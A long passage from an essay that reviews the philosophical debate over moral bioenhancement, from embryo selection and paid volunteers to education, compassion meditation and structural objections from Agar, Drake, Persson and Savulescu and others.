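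Walker cites evidence that genetic differences explain 30 to 50 per cent of the differences between people in many personality traits. He emphasises agreeableness, which includes helpfulness and compassion. His hopes of finding the genes now look dated, because he pointed to early studies linking single genes to traits such as sensation-seeking, and later research found that personality depends on very many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

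Suppose a genetic test explains 2 per cent of the variation in how caring people are, and parents choose the highest-scoring of five embryos. The best of five is on average 1.16 SD above the mean, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, so the expected gain is 1.16 × √(0.02 ÷ 2), or about 0.12 SD. A test that explained 40 per cent of the variation, which does not exist, would bring a gain of about 0.52 SD.

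Walker also argues that evil exists in every known society, so better socialisation alone will never eliminate it. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker and colleagues quote Robert Sprinkle's reply that this ought to lower rather than raise our hopes of eliminating evil. Walker's reasoning also has a gap. His heritability figures concern differences between people, but if everyone shares a capacity for cruelty, parents cannot remove it by choosing one embryo over another.

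Walker's main ethical claim is that every objection to his project also applies to upbringing. Since nobody thinks these objections rule out teaching children to be honest, he argues, they should not rule out genetic selection either. He calls this the "companions in innocence" argument. He assumes that other kinds of biological enhancement, such as stronger immune systems, are already permissible.

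One objection is that children selected for their genes would only be acting out a program. Walker imagines cloning a virtuous man, Abdul. Abdul's genes did not prevent him from being virtuous, so they can't prevent his clone from being virtuous, though they wouldn't guarantee it either. Genes may make virtue easier to learn, but a child with excellent genes could still turn out badly in a Nazi youth camp.

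Another objection is that virtue would deserve less praise if it came more easily. Walker describes identical twins, Jill and Lil, who grow up equally virtuous, although Jill's family and society taught her almost nothing about virtue and Lil's worked hard to teach her. Jill may deserve more praise, but nobody concludes that Lil's parents should have neglected her moral education. *Genetically engineered people* (2016) endorses the comparison and extends it to worries about autonomy.

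These replies succeed against anyone who rejects genetic selection in principle. The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the two methods work.

Upbringing is easier to undo than genetic enhancement, although not completely. Adults often abandon their parents' values, but no one can have a different early childhood. Walker makes the speculative suggestion that scientists might build genes that a person could switch off with an injection. This would not help people who were selected as embryos, because their genes are ordinary and have no such switch. Editing is harder to reverse because the person may pass the change on to children and grandchildren.

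Upbringing also gives children a chance to answer back. A girl whose father tells her never to lie can ask why he told her grandmother that he liked the scarf, and he may have to think again. No such exchange is possible with an embryo. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, rejects Jürgen Habermas's related objection that genetic choices fix a child's future and treat the child as an object. If Walker is right that genes only make virtue easier to learn, the girl can still argue with her father about honesty, even though she had no say in how easily it would come to her. A baby has no say in its early upbringing either. The complaint is also stronger against editing embryos than against selecting them, because selection changes no one. If her parents had chosen another embryo, a different child would have been born.

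The comparison between embryo selection and upbringing is weakest on precision. Both are imprecise, but parents can correct an upbringing as they go. If a child becomes so trusting that other children take advantage of him, his parents can teach him caution. Parents who select an embryo make one choice, years before they see the result. Walker's own discussion of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments shows how a trait that seems good could also lead to serious harm. In one version, 26 of 40 people went on giving what they thought were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. Walker suggests that they may have been showing fidelity to a promise, or a respect for authority that is useful when people pay their taxes. Parents who selected for such a trait might get a conscientious citizen or someone who would torture people when told to. Parents therefore need much better evidence before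 selecting for a trait than before teaching it.

### Rakić's middle position

Vojin Rakić agrees with Persson and Savulescu that people often fail to do what they believe is right, and thinks Harris dismisses this problem too easily by relying on cognitive enhancement. But in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), Rakić rejects compulsion and proposes that people should choose moral enhancement for themselves.

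Rakić argues that even compulsory enhancement could only reduce the risk of ultimate harm, not eliminate it, and that this is not enough to justify forcing people (summarised in Carter 2015, *Putting a Price on Empathy*). This argument is weak by itself, because seat-belt laws also only reduce the risk of death, and few people think that makes them unjustified. Rakić also needs his claim that losing our freedom would itself be a form of ultimate harm.

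Rakić (2019), in *Genome Editing for Involuntary Moral Enhancement*, puts editing an embryo's genes in a separate category, "involuntary", which is neither voluntary nor compulsory. An embryo can't agree to the change, but it has no will to override. The same is true of a newborn baby, so the category covers more than genome editing. It also leaves out the parents, for whom the editing is voluntary if they choose it and compulsory if the law requires it.

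### Who would volunteer?

Persson and Savulescu's worry about who would volunteer also applies to Rakić's proposal. Carter notes that some of the people who most need enhancement may not realise they have a problem, some may not care, and some may enjoy being ruthless.

In a survey that Carter cites, Riis and colleagues asked healthy young people which of 19 traits they would be willing to enhance. Only 13 per cent were willing to enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness, the lowest figures of the 19. Participants also rated these two traits as the most fundamental to who they were. If 9 per cent of a population took a treatment that raised kindness by 0.3 SD, the average would rise by less than 0.03 SD. Many of the volunteers would probably be kind already.

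Johanna Ahola-Launonen applied this point to climate change on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog. As Symons reports in *Alas, moral bioenhancement won't stop climate change*, she argued that too few people would accept the offer to make a real difference. She also doubted that telling people their moral biology is flawed is a good way to change their minds. A rough calculation supports her. If 9 per cent of equally polluting people volunteered and then halved their emissions, the total would fall by 4.5 per cent, and less if the volunteers already polluted less than average. But this calculation leaves out politics, where a determined minority can sometimes win a law that binds everyone.

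In *Climate Change, Moral Bioenhancement and the Ultimate Mostropic*, Rueda (2020) sets aside the technical obstacles by imagining a safe, effective and extremely cheap pill that improves moral thinking, feeling and motivation. He still finds both compulsory and voluntary programmes unappealing as a way to mitigate climate change, and argues that the solutions have to be mainly political.

### Should governments pay people to enhance themselves?

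To address low uptake, Rakić proposes rewarding volunteers with tax reductions, school allowances for their children, retirement benefits and affirmative action. The rewards would also compensate them for the risk that becoming more empathetic would make them easier to manipulate. Mitchell (2012), a hostile commentary, quotes a similar proposal by Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache for voluntary biomedical changes that would help people limit climate change, possibly with tax breaks.

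Michael Selgelid objects that incentives make people less free to refuse, because refusing means giving up the reward. Carter reports Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller's reply that a genuine offer can't coerce anyone, though it may cloud someone's judgement. How free people are to refuse depends largely on the size of the reward and on what they have without it. Turning down a small tax rebate is easier than turning down a retirement benefit when the alternative is poverty in old age.

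Such offers may not put the most pressure on the poor. Carter cites a study of willingness to join clinical trials in which, after the payment increased, 37 per cent of the richer participants were willing to take part, compared with 20 per cent of the poorer ones. She warns that this result might not hold across society.

Her own objection is that many people would be outraged by the offer. Psychologists call it a "taboo trade-off" when someone exchanges something sacred, such as friendship, for something ordinary, such as money. If people regard empathy and kindness as central to who they are, a payment for changing them may look like an attempt to buy part of the self. A large payment might also make people suspect that the treatment is dangerous. Carter would drop the incentives and market the treatment better. Riis and colleagues found that people were more willing to enhance a fundamental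 trait when told the treatment would enable them to be themselves. But the trait they tested was ease in meeting strangers, which people consider less fundamental than kindness.

Carter's prediction is plausible but untested. The survey asked people whether they wanted to enhance their kindness but did not offer them money to do it. Someone who sees no point in becoming kinder might be insulted by a tax rebate, or might accept it.

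Paid volunteers would also fall outside the case Douglas defended, in which Smith chooses enhancement for the best possible reasons. That may not matter much, since the neo-Nazi at the rally ended up with better motives despite his reasons for going. Affirmative action creates a more practical problem, because employers would need to know who had taken the treatment, and people like Jim would then know whom they could safely cheat.

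Incentives would probably work best on people who are indifferent to moral enhancement, or who already want to change but keep putting it off. Incentives would do little to stop a lone attacker, who could claim the money for taking a daily pill and throw the pills away.

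## The case for relying on education and contemplative training

Compulsory and voluntary programmes of moral bioenhancement both need a treatment that nobody has invented. Parents, schools and meditation teachers already try to improve people morally, and some authors think society should rely on them.

### Moral improvement through reasoning and knowledge

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris argued that only two approaches to moral enhancement are reliable, now or in the foreseeable future. One is socialisation, education and parental supervision, which people have used for millennia. The other is cognitive enhancement that improves thinking in general. He expected little from attempts to strengthen particular moral emotions.

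His reason is that acting well depends on understanding what one's actions will do. The neighbour who wrongly thinks that an offer of help would insult the old woman already wants to help her, and more sympathy would not correct his mistake. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every cold may do so out of kindness, but she is helping resistant bacteria to spread. Making her kinder could make this worse, while a good course in microbiology might lead her to stop.

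Persson and Savulescu agree with Harris that education works against racism, but they suspect that anti-racism often hides xenophobia that resurfaces when, for example, resources become scarce. They cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Rwanda partly supports Harris, though, because extremist radio stations had broadcast lies to Hutu listeners for months about what the Tutsi were planning.

Persson and Savulescu's main objection is weakness of will. Harris himself wrote that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Persson and Savulescu give the example of paedophiles, whose risk of offending falls when hormonal treatment reduces their sex drive, and say that no form of cognitive enhancement works as well.

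This objection is a good one against relying on cleverness but weaker against relying on upbringing, because parents and teachers do more than supply information. A father who makes his daughter take turns every day is training a habit, and she may have it long before she can explain why taking turns is fair.

Some authors propose that AI do part of the moral tutoring. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu suggest an adviser that applies the user's own values, while Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggest a Socratic questioner. Richter (2026) objects in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that these proposals lack a worked-out account of moral expertise. He adds that an adviser that mostly agrees with its user removes the resistance people need to develop their own judgement.

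### Compassion as a skill

Contemplative training aims to change people's motivation. Its teachers regard compassion as a skill that improves with practice. The best-known exercises are loving-kindness meditation, in which people silently wish others well, and compassion meditation, in which they wish others free from suffering. Both come from Buddhism, but many courses now teach secular versions.

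Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, describe the usual ingredients. A typical session might go like this:

1. **A loved one.** The meditator pictures someone she loves, perhaps a sister who has been ill, and silently repeats phrases such as "May you be safe" and "May you be free from suffering". She pays attention to any warmth she feels and to any wish to help.
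2. **Herself.** She recalls some trouble of her own and directs the same phrases at herself.
3. **A stranger.** She pictures someone she sees but doesn't know, such as a bus driver, and tries to wish him well just as sincerely.
4. **A difficult person.** She does the same for someone with whom she is in conflict, such as a colleague who took credit for her work.
5. **Everyone.** She extends the wish to all people.

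Practitioners start the exercise with people they easily feel this way about, then extend the feeling to people for whom it is harder. They can also do it while walking, directing the phrases at passers-by. Courses usually teach practitioners to keep their attention steady when they encounter suffering, so that they neither look away nor feel overwhelmed.

A person can wish the colleague well and still hold her accountable. According to Weng and colleagues, in contemplative traditions the motive for an action matters more than the action itself, so even a punishment can be compassionate if it protects future victims or helps the offender change.

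Singer argues that compassion practice avoids the distress that empathy alone can produce. Her group's early evidence came from one man, the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. While he lay in a brain scanner, the researchers asked him to think about neglected, starving children from an orphanage documentary he had seen the day before. When he only shared their pain, he felt intense distress, and activity rose in brain regions that typically respond to other people's pain. When he switched to compassion, the distress eased, he felt warmth and a strong wish to help, and activity rose in regions associated with reward. In most people empathy comes first and compassion may follow, but Singer reports that Ricard can go straight to compassion.

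Ricard had practised for decades and knew what each state was supposed to feel like, so his case shows only what is possible for an expert. Singer's later experiments with beginners make the claim more credible, and some trials have found that beginners become more generous.

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept that meditation strengthened Ricard's compassion but doubt that it could do enough for people who are naturally less altruistic or unwilling to train as much. They add that some people, especially psychopaths, show no noticeable concern even when faced with the most vivid picture of someone else's suffering. Biomedical means may be the only feasible way to improve them morally.

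Persson and Savulescu are probably right that meditation won't reach everyone, but their own account of empathy supports the contemplative case for most other people. They hold that people can choose to imagine what someone else feels, and that doing so vividly tends to produce sympathy and a wish to help. Seeing the other person as hostile, disgusting or part of a despised group stops people from doing this. The third and fourth steps of the meditation give practice in imagining the feelings of people with whom this is hard. By contrast, Persson and Savulescu concede that the benefits of oxytocin tend to be limited to a person's own group unless moral reasoning extends them.

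### Moral change without biological change

The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. The two dates are about three generations apart, far too short a time for evolution to have made people noticeably kinder. Violence has also declined. Persson and Savulescu cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars killed 100 million people, but would have killed two billion at the death rate of a typical tribal society.

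The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They focus on "inclusivist" morality, which extends moral concern to all people and some animals, regardless of their group or usefulness. They think people's hostility to outsiders depends on their environment rather than being fixed by evolution, and compare it to the armour that certain water fleas grow only when there are signs of predators. People likewise become hostile when they detect signs that once accompanied danger from outsiders, such as attack, disease or competition for food. In a safe and prosperous society, they can be more inclusive, and can reflect on their moral rules and revise them.

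Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle to biomedical enhancement, but they doubt that it will play a "necessary or even major role" in future moral progress. They point out that the threat of punishment affects behaviour much more than oxytocin does.

Persson and Savulescu reply that safety might end hostility without producing concern. A merchant may trade peacefully with foreigners for years and not care whether they starve once they have nothing left to sell. The theory doesn't explain how people go from tolerating outsiders to caring about them, but the history of abolition suggests that they can. In the 1790s, several hundred thousand people in Britain gave up sugar because slaves had grown it. They had never met the slaves and had nothing to gain from them.

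Whether moral teaching deserves the credit is less clear. Slavery ended in Haiti through a revolution and in the United States through a civil war. Siam, a Buddhist kingdom, did not fully abolish it until 1905, although Buddhists had taught compassion for more than two thousand years. Siam is a weak test of contemplative training, since most lay Buddhists did not meditate. But history is much better evidence for a mixture of law, protest, prosperity and teaching than for teaching alone.

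### Cooperation among strangers since 1956

Laboratory experiments measure recent change more directly. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 studies of "social dilemmas", with 63,342 participants. In a typical study, each of four strangers receives 10 dollars and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so everyone is tempted to keep their money. But if all four contribute everything, each goes home with 20 dollars.

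Researchers found that cooperation among Americans in experiments rose slightly between 1956 and 2017, though many people believe that Americans have become more selfish. After adjustment for differences between the experiments, the average cooperation rate rose from 38 per cent to 46 per cent, according to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*.

The finding has limits. About 93 per cent of the participants were college students, and the year of an experiment explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in cooperation, according to the study's supplementary materials. In one analysis, cooperation rose between 1968 and 1999 and then stopped rising, but in another, which divided the years differently, there was no clear change in any single period.

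The design of the experiment mattered more than the decade in which it was run. In the researchers' statistical model, letting participants talk to each other was associated with a difference equivalent to a rise from 38 to about 51 per cent, and allowing sanctions with a rise to about 48 per cent. The model compares different studies, so other differences between them may explain part of these gaps. Still, the results fit Buchanan and Powell's view that circumstances and institutions can change behaviour a great deal while human nature stays the same.

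Nobody knows why cooperation rose. Paul van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests in VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* that city life makes people depend on strangers, so they gradually learn to cooperate with them. Cooperation was higher after periods of greater wealth, urbanisation and income inequality. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations may be spurious, because most of these things rose steadily over the same decades.

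Cooperation has also risen in China. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 and found a larger rise than in the United States, in less time. But *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* reports that students' scores on empathy questionnaires fell between 2009 and 2019, and cites a similar fall among American students between 1979 and 2009. The two trends are compatible, since people's descriptions of themselves poorly predict how they behave in games. They also suggest that people can become more cooperative without becoming more empathetic.

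### Is moral teaching too slow?

Persson and Savulescu say that people have improved very little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has advanced. In their 2019 reply to Buchanan and Powell, they argue that people can still learn important things about morality from Buddha and Socrates, while the physics of their time is obsolete.

The test compares the ancient world's best moral teachers with its ordinary science. Much of the ancient world's ordinary morality is as obsolete as its science. Aristotle defended slavery, and Roman crowds watched men kill each other for entertainment. Socrates still has something to teach, but it does not follow that most people today behave as most people did in his time.

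Buchanan and Powell describe the last few centuries as a time of "monumental moral progress". Persson and Savulescu answer that this is mainly progress in official ideals, such as declarations of human rights, and that people's motives have changed much less. They cite Myanmar's gross violations of those rights and the genocides that seemingly civilised societies committed in the twentieth century. They add that the American Wild West became a civilised society within a century, surely without a fundamental moral change in its people.

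But this example helps their opponents. If a violent society can become fairly peaceful in a century without a change in its people's basic motives, preventing violence may not require better motives. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* makes a related point about the claim that human morality evolved for small groups. It argues that what ultimately matters is whether a disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it, rather than where it came from.

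Persson and Savulescu have a better reply about laws. They argue that punishing people who harm the climate would give even selfish people a reason to stop, but selfish voters would not pass such a law. Abolition is again the best counterexample. In 1833 Parliament voted to free most of the slaves in the British Empire and to spend £20 million, a huge sum at the time, compensating their owners. British taxpayers paid for a reform that mainly benefited distant people without a vote. However, future generations are in a weaker position than the slaves were, because they cannot rebel, petition or describe what is happening to them.

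Moral bioenhancement is also open to the objection that it is too slow. Persson and Savulescu admit that discovering and applying the techniques will take time, "quite possibly too much time", and they share Buchanan and Powell's doubt that a treatment could reach enough people quickly enough. They claim only that moral bioenhancement may be necessary, and they would be satisfied with cognitive means if those turned out to be enough. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they describe biomedical enhancement as one part of an approach that would include cultural and social measures, and no "magic bullet". Adults can at least start contemplative training now, without waiting for a new generation to pass through school.

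They also have to explain how people with weak moral motivation would adopt the treatment. They answer that people can plan ahead. Someone who knows he ought to drive and fly less, and expects to give in to temptation, could decide in a calm moment to take something that strengthens his resolve. But in the same calm moment he could sell his car or vote for a fuel tax. People motivated enough to arrange their own enhancement may also be motivated enough to arrange other solutions.

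None of this removes the danger from lone attackers, most of whom will have been taught at school that murder is wrong. Persson and Savulescu accept that wars have become less frequent but point out that weapons have become far more destructive. By Pinker's figures, one additional war that killed 1.9 billion people would have cancelled the twentieth century's entire improvement over tribal societies.

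## The case against trying to engineer moral character

Persson and Savulescu want to prevent wars and other disasters by making people morally better, and many supporters of contemplative training hope for something similar. Some critics think they are wrong about what causes those disasters. Others doubt that strengthening a trait such as empathy can improve a person's character.

### Do bad motives cause climate change, poverty and war?

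In *Moral Bioenhancement*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Arleen Salles (2014) argue that the debate rests on doubtful assumptions, including that humanity's worst problems come mainly from the moral failings of individuals. In a passage Symons quotes in *Is moral bioehancement even possible?*, they object that this assumption ignores the "social, cultural, political, economic" forces that make war, famine and poverty possible and often promote them.

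The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz made a similar objection to *Unfit for the Future*. He argued that some social processes might continue even if individual minds changed, and that "incessant economic growth" is the main cause of the exploitation of natural resources.

Anna, a hypothetical nurse, cares about climate change but lives 20 kilometres from her hospital, and no bus runs between them. She drives there and back 220 days a year in a car that emits 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, which adds up to about 1.5 tonnes a year. If she cared twice as much, she could share the car with a colleague two days a week, which would cut her emissions to 1.2 tonnes. If the council ran a reasonably full bus that emitted 50 grams per passenger-kilometre, taking it would cut them to 0.44 tonnes. Her neighbour, who doesn't care about the climate, might take the bus too because it costs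 less than petrol.

Good motives are sometimes not enough, even when nearly everyone has them. Forty of Anna's neighbours might gladly take a bus, but somebody still has to plan the route and pay the driver. An operator who ran it at a loss out of kindness would eventually go bankrupt.

Something similar seems to happen with climate policy. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of 40 countries, 78 per cent of people wanted their country to sign an international agreement to limit emissions. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement that December, yet global emissions later reached new highs. Support was 87 per cent in Western Europe but only 69 per cent in the United States, and political culture is a much more plausible explanation for that gap than biology.

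### Would better people choose better institutions?

One reply is that people also choose their institutions. Anna and her neighbours could elect a council that pays for a bus, and whether they do depends partly on how much they care about emissions.

Persson and Savulescu, in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, concede to Bublitz that enhancing a few people, even powerful ones, would probably not reform a society. But they ask why improving "most of the cogs" would not make the machine work better, and they deny that any social structure could survive a change in the minds of a large majority. They argue that economic growth is a product of human psychology. If most people throughout history had thought like Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who is said to have lived in a barrel, humanity would not be close to exhausting the planet's resources. They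 would accept the end of capitalism if the necessary enhancement brought it about.

*Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* points out that the United Nations decades ago set rich countries the modest goal of giving 0.7 per cent of GDP to reduce global inequality, and that only a few have reached it. The target and the aid agencies already exist. Voters could insist that their governments pay, but mostly they don't.

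The Diogenes example shows only that an enormous shift in people's values would change the economy. Nobody has a treatment or a course that turns ordinary people into ascetics. The more useful question is how much a modest change in motives would affect politics.

Suppose 45 per cent of voters support a carbon tax, and their support depends entirely on how altruistic they are. If altruism is normally distributed, raising everyone's by 0.3 standard deviations (SD) would increase support to 57 per cent, and the tax would pass. But people also vote on the basis of income, party loyalty and whether they believe the tax will work. If a one-SD rise in altruism increased the inclination to support the tax by only 0.2 SD, support would rise to 47 per cent and the tax would fail. The tax would pass only if a one-SD rise in altruism increased that inclination by more than about 0.42 SD.

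Symons reports that de Melo-Martín and Salles doubt that moral enhancement would necessarily increase support for good reforms. Compassion can lead people to vote in opposite ways. A woman who feels for flood victims in Bangladesh may vote to close a coal mine, while her equally compassionate brother votes to keep it open because he knows the miners.

In war, good motives may also fail because nobody can see them. Two peaceful governments may both keep building missiles if neither can be sure the other is peaceful, and a treaty with inspections would help them more than extra goodwill. However, very few people can start a nuclear war, so the character of each matters a great deal. In 1971 the psychologist Kenneth Clark used his presidential address to the American Psychological Association to propose requiring leaders to take drugs that would stop them from using their power destructively.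 That proposal suits nuclear weapons much better than climate change, to which billions of people contribute.

The structural objection therefore defeats the view that better motives alone can solve these problems. But motives still matter, because a bus service, a carbon tax and an aid budget all need enough people who are willing to pay for them.

### Is any trait good in every situation?

A second group of objections concerns the traits themselves. Aggression can be useful, as it is for Douglas's passer-by who has to stop an assault, and empathy can lead people to make bad decisions. A hospital official might have to choose which of ten patients gets a kidney after meeting only one of them, a six-year-old girl who showed her some drawings. A drug that increased the official's empathy might make her more tempted to put the girl ahead of sicker patients whom she knows only by name.

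Persson and Savulescu count the tendency to care more about particular individuals than about "statistical lives" among the evolved limits of human moral psychology. A drug that only amplified empathy could therefore strengthen one of the biases they want to overcome.

Aristotle wrote that anyone can get angry, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree and at the right time. On this view, a virtuous person differs from others mainly in knowing when a feeling is appropriate and what to do about it. De Melo-Martín and Salles similarly argue that improving a person's motives or dispositions would not necessarily make them act morally, because acting morally also requires awareness of the situation and sophisticated reasoning.

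Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that if every drug with pleasant effects on behaviour counts as a moral enhancer, then so do alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana. A few drinks may make a man friendlier to his rivals, but they may also make him start a fight.

De Melo-Martín (2018), in *The Trouble With Moral Enhancement*, finds the same difficulty in the evidence. Researchers often measure prejudice by how quickly people link a social group with negative words. She cites research on whether such links always come from hostility or may sometimes come from empathy. A woman may associate a persecuted minority with suffering because she has read about its history and is angry on its behalf. If a drug lowered her score, it might have made her less prejudiced, or merely less aware of injustice.

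Persson and Savulescu reply that some traits are more clearly moral than others. According to de Melo-Martín, they regard altruism as essentially moral, unlike courage or strength of will, which criminals can also have. This is partly persuasive, since courage makes a bank robber more dangerous, while concern for the cashiers would make him less so. But altruism can be selective. Psychologists use the term parochial altruism for generosity towards one's own group combined with indifference or hostility to outsiders. A young man may join a militia out of devotion to his village and then burn down the next one. The stronger sense of justice that Persson and Savulescu also want might restrain him, but only if he judged correctly what was just. If he believes that the other village stole his grandfather's land, a stronger sense of justice might make him more eager to burn it.

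None of this refutes Douglas's modest claim that weakening such emotions would improve some people. A man who loses his temper every day would almost certainly be better off calmer, even if he might need his anger once in ten years to protect somebody. The objection is much stronger for people near the middle of the range, whose anger or sympathy already fits most of the situations they face.

### Can more empathy make judgement worse?

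The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that attempts to significantly improve people of ordinary moral character would almost inevitably make them morally worse. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), he accepts that the idea of a treatment that gives everyone the moral outlook of an environmentalist such as Rachel Carson is coherent, but he doubts that any pill or injection will directly produce better moral judgements. He expects real treatments to strengthen one of the abilities that contribute to moral judgement instead.

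Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, identifies four of these abilities in Agar's argument:

- broad empathy, for a wide range of people or other beings
- deep empathy, for a few people one knows well
- moral reasoning
- moral commitment, which is the ability to act on one's own judgements

According to Agar, good judgement depends on the balance between these abilities rather than on how strong each one is. He imagines a mother who breaks into a hospital, steals a dialysis machine and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education for her child. She is right that parents should give special consideration to their children, but she gives this far too much weight compared with the principle that everyone with similar needs deserves similar treatment.

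Suppose, using invented numbers, that better schooling would benefit her child by 1 unit and losing the machine would harm the hospital's patients by 20 units. She cares ten times as much about her child as about a stranger, so she compares 10 with 20 and leaves the machine alone. If a drug triples her deep empathy, she compares 30 with 20 and steals it. If the drug also triples her concern for strangers, she compares 30 with 60 and leaves it alone. She steals the machine because her concern for her child has grown relative to her concern for strangers, even though the drug only gave her more of something good.

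Agar also worries about people who become exceptionally good at understanding moral arguments and acting on them. Someone with ordinary empathy and extraordinary commitment might turn to terrorism because an argument seemed to justify it, where most people would hesitate and wonder whether the argument was wrong.

Treating a deficit is different, because a psychopath with very little empathy already has an imbalance, and raising his empathy to a normal level would reduce it. Agar treats morally normal people as "reference points" because he thinks they can understand moral arguments and act on the conclusions, even though they are not always right. Similarly, iron tablets help someone with an iron deficiency, but large doses can poison a person whose iron level is already normal. A doctor treating a deficit also knows what level to aim for, because billions of people live with normal levels.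 Nobody has comparable experience of people whose empathy a drug has raised far above normal.

Drake replies that Agar recognises only deficient, normal and excessive levels and leaves out exceptionally good ones. Empathy varies continuously, so a modest increase would leave most people well within the normal range. But Agar can answer that some people are already near the top, and that even a gain of 0.3 standard deviations would almost double the number at the upper extreme.

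Drake's example of exceptional empathy is Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Tutu struggled not to cry out as victims testified, yet he also sympathised with the white guards and officers, who he thought deserved a chance to show remorse. His case shows that great empathy need not damage judgement. But he had decades of experience as a priest and campaigner, and his empathy was unusually broad as well as deep. He may have had the balance Agar has in mind.

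Drake also points out that women score higher on empathy than men on average, and cites a study that attributes men's lower charitable giving to this difference. Raising an average man's empathy to the average woman's level would presumably not make his judgement worse, and might make him more generous. The claim about judgement is convincing, but the claim about generosity is less so, since the women in Böckler and colleagues' 2016 study behaved less altruistically than the men.

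Drake's best argument is that normal judgement is a poor standard. He describes a parent with $160,000 whose child has places at MIT and the less prestigious Penn State. Choosing Penn State would save $40,000, enough to vaccinate 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against five serious diseases at $14.21 each. The parent pays for MIT, and hardly anyone would blame her. Yet even if only one in a hundred of those children would die without the vaccines, she has given up the chance to save 28 lives for a slightly better education.

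A critic could answer that the parent's choice is not comparable to the mother's theft, because stealing a machine from patients is worse than failing to help strangers. Drake judges both by their consequences and argues that nobody can defend normal intuitions by appealing to those same intuitions. But he can refute Agar's claim that excesses are as bad as deficiencies without winning that dispute. He only has to show that ordinary people could care somewhat more about strangers without judging worse, and the university example makes that very plausible.

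Drake does not claim that moral bioenhancement would be safe. Agar has identified a real way for it to fail, but "almost inevitable" is too strong. The danger depends on which ability a treatment strengthens, by how much and in whom, and researchers can't yet quantify it. In a note to her 2018 paper, de Melo-Martín complains that talk of "risks" in this debate makes ignorance look like something people can calculate and control.

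### Did the critics misread Persson and Savulescu?

Persson and Savulescu say that many of their critics attack a position they don't hold. In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), they respond to Sparrow and to the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who had criticised them in his book *Better Humans?* Persson and Savulescu defend only a "cautious" proposal, in which bioenhancement would work alongside moral education and reforms of laws and other institutions. They distinguish this from a "confident" proposal, in which bioenhancement would solve the great moral problems more or less by itself.

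Persson and Savulescu had accused their critics of misunderstanding them, and Hauskeller returned the accusation in the title of his reply, *The Art of Misunderstanding Critics* (2016). A central disagreement is over their claim that teaching small children a language, a religion or basic moral rules is as "effective, irresistible, and irrevocable" as a biomedical intervention is likely to be. Hauskeller replied that educating children is not like filling an empty container with beliefs and dispositions and then sealing it.

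Persson and Savulescu are right that a healthy toddler cannot refuse to learn a first language. They add that nobody can teach infants with arguments they cannot yet follow. But the claim that children cannot refuse what they are taught is much less plausible for morality. Most parents have seen a child hit her brother again after being told not to, and many adults have left the religion they were raised in.

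The charge that critics misread them has some basis, because the cautious position does appear in their work. In 2012, for example, they admitted that researchers may never find suitable treatments. But the comparison with fluoride in the water gave readers some reason to expect a bolder position.

The cautious version also answers much of the structural objection, since it includes institutional reform, but it is a much weaker claim. Powell and Buchanan accepted it but found it "not a very interesting argument", because it doesn't specify how important biomedical means would be. Persson and Savulescu answered that the claim is still controversial, since some philosophers deny that biomedical means should play any part. They also think it is too early to rank biomedical means against cultural ones. That is reasonable for research in its infancy, but it leaves open whether bioenhancement would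 make a large difference or a trivial one. In *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) describes the wider debate as extremely polarised, with no consensus on any relevant aspect.

### Which objections also apply to education?

The structural objection applies to education and meditation as much as to drugs. A compassion course would not provide Anna with a bus, and it might do harm if her employer offered it instead of fixing a problem. *Adverse Moral Selection*, a paper on moral injury among clinicians, argues that resilience training offered instead of better working conditions makes people more tolerant of bad ones. A nurse on an understaffed ward might learn to stay calm about patients who wait hours for pain relief, when she ought to complain. The argument is theoretical, not experimental, and the paper does not extend it to forms of support that preserve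 people's moral agency while their conditions improve. *From a Reflective Inquiry to a Proposed Revised Moral Formation*, which discusses the training of health professionals, likewise holds that individual moral education is still necessary but that institutions must create conditions in which people can act ethically.

Education does have one advantage here, because it can teach people how institutions work. A teacher can explain to Anna how the council sets its transport budget and whom to petition, whereas a pill could at most make her more willing to find out.

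The objection about context applies to any course that trains only a single feeling. It applies less to good teaching, which works through particular cases. A boy who learns that he should always tell the truth may announce to a classmate that her singing is terrible. His teacher can then explain the difference between lying and keeping an unkind opinion to himself. Over hundreds of such corrections he learns when a rule applies, which he could not learn just by becoming more honest.

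Training can also create the imbalance Agar fears. In Singer's experiment, training in empathy alone left volunteers more distressed, and compassion training then reversed the effect. A school that taught loyalty for ten years and never taught pupils to question authority could do far more lasting damage. But teachers and parents can correct such mistakes while the teaching is still under way.

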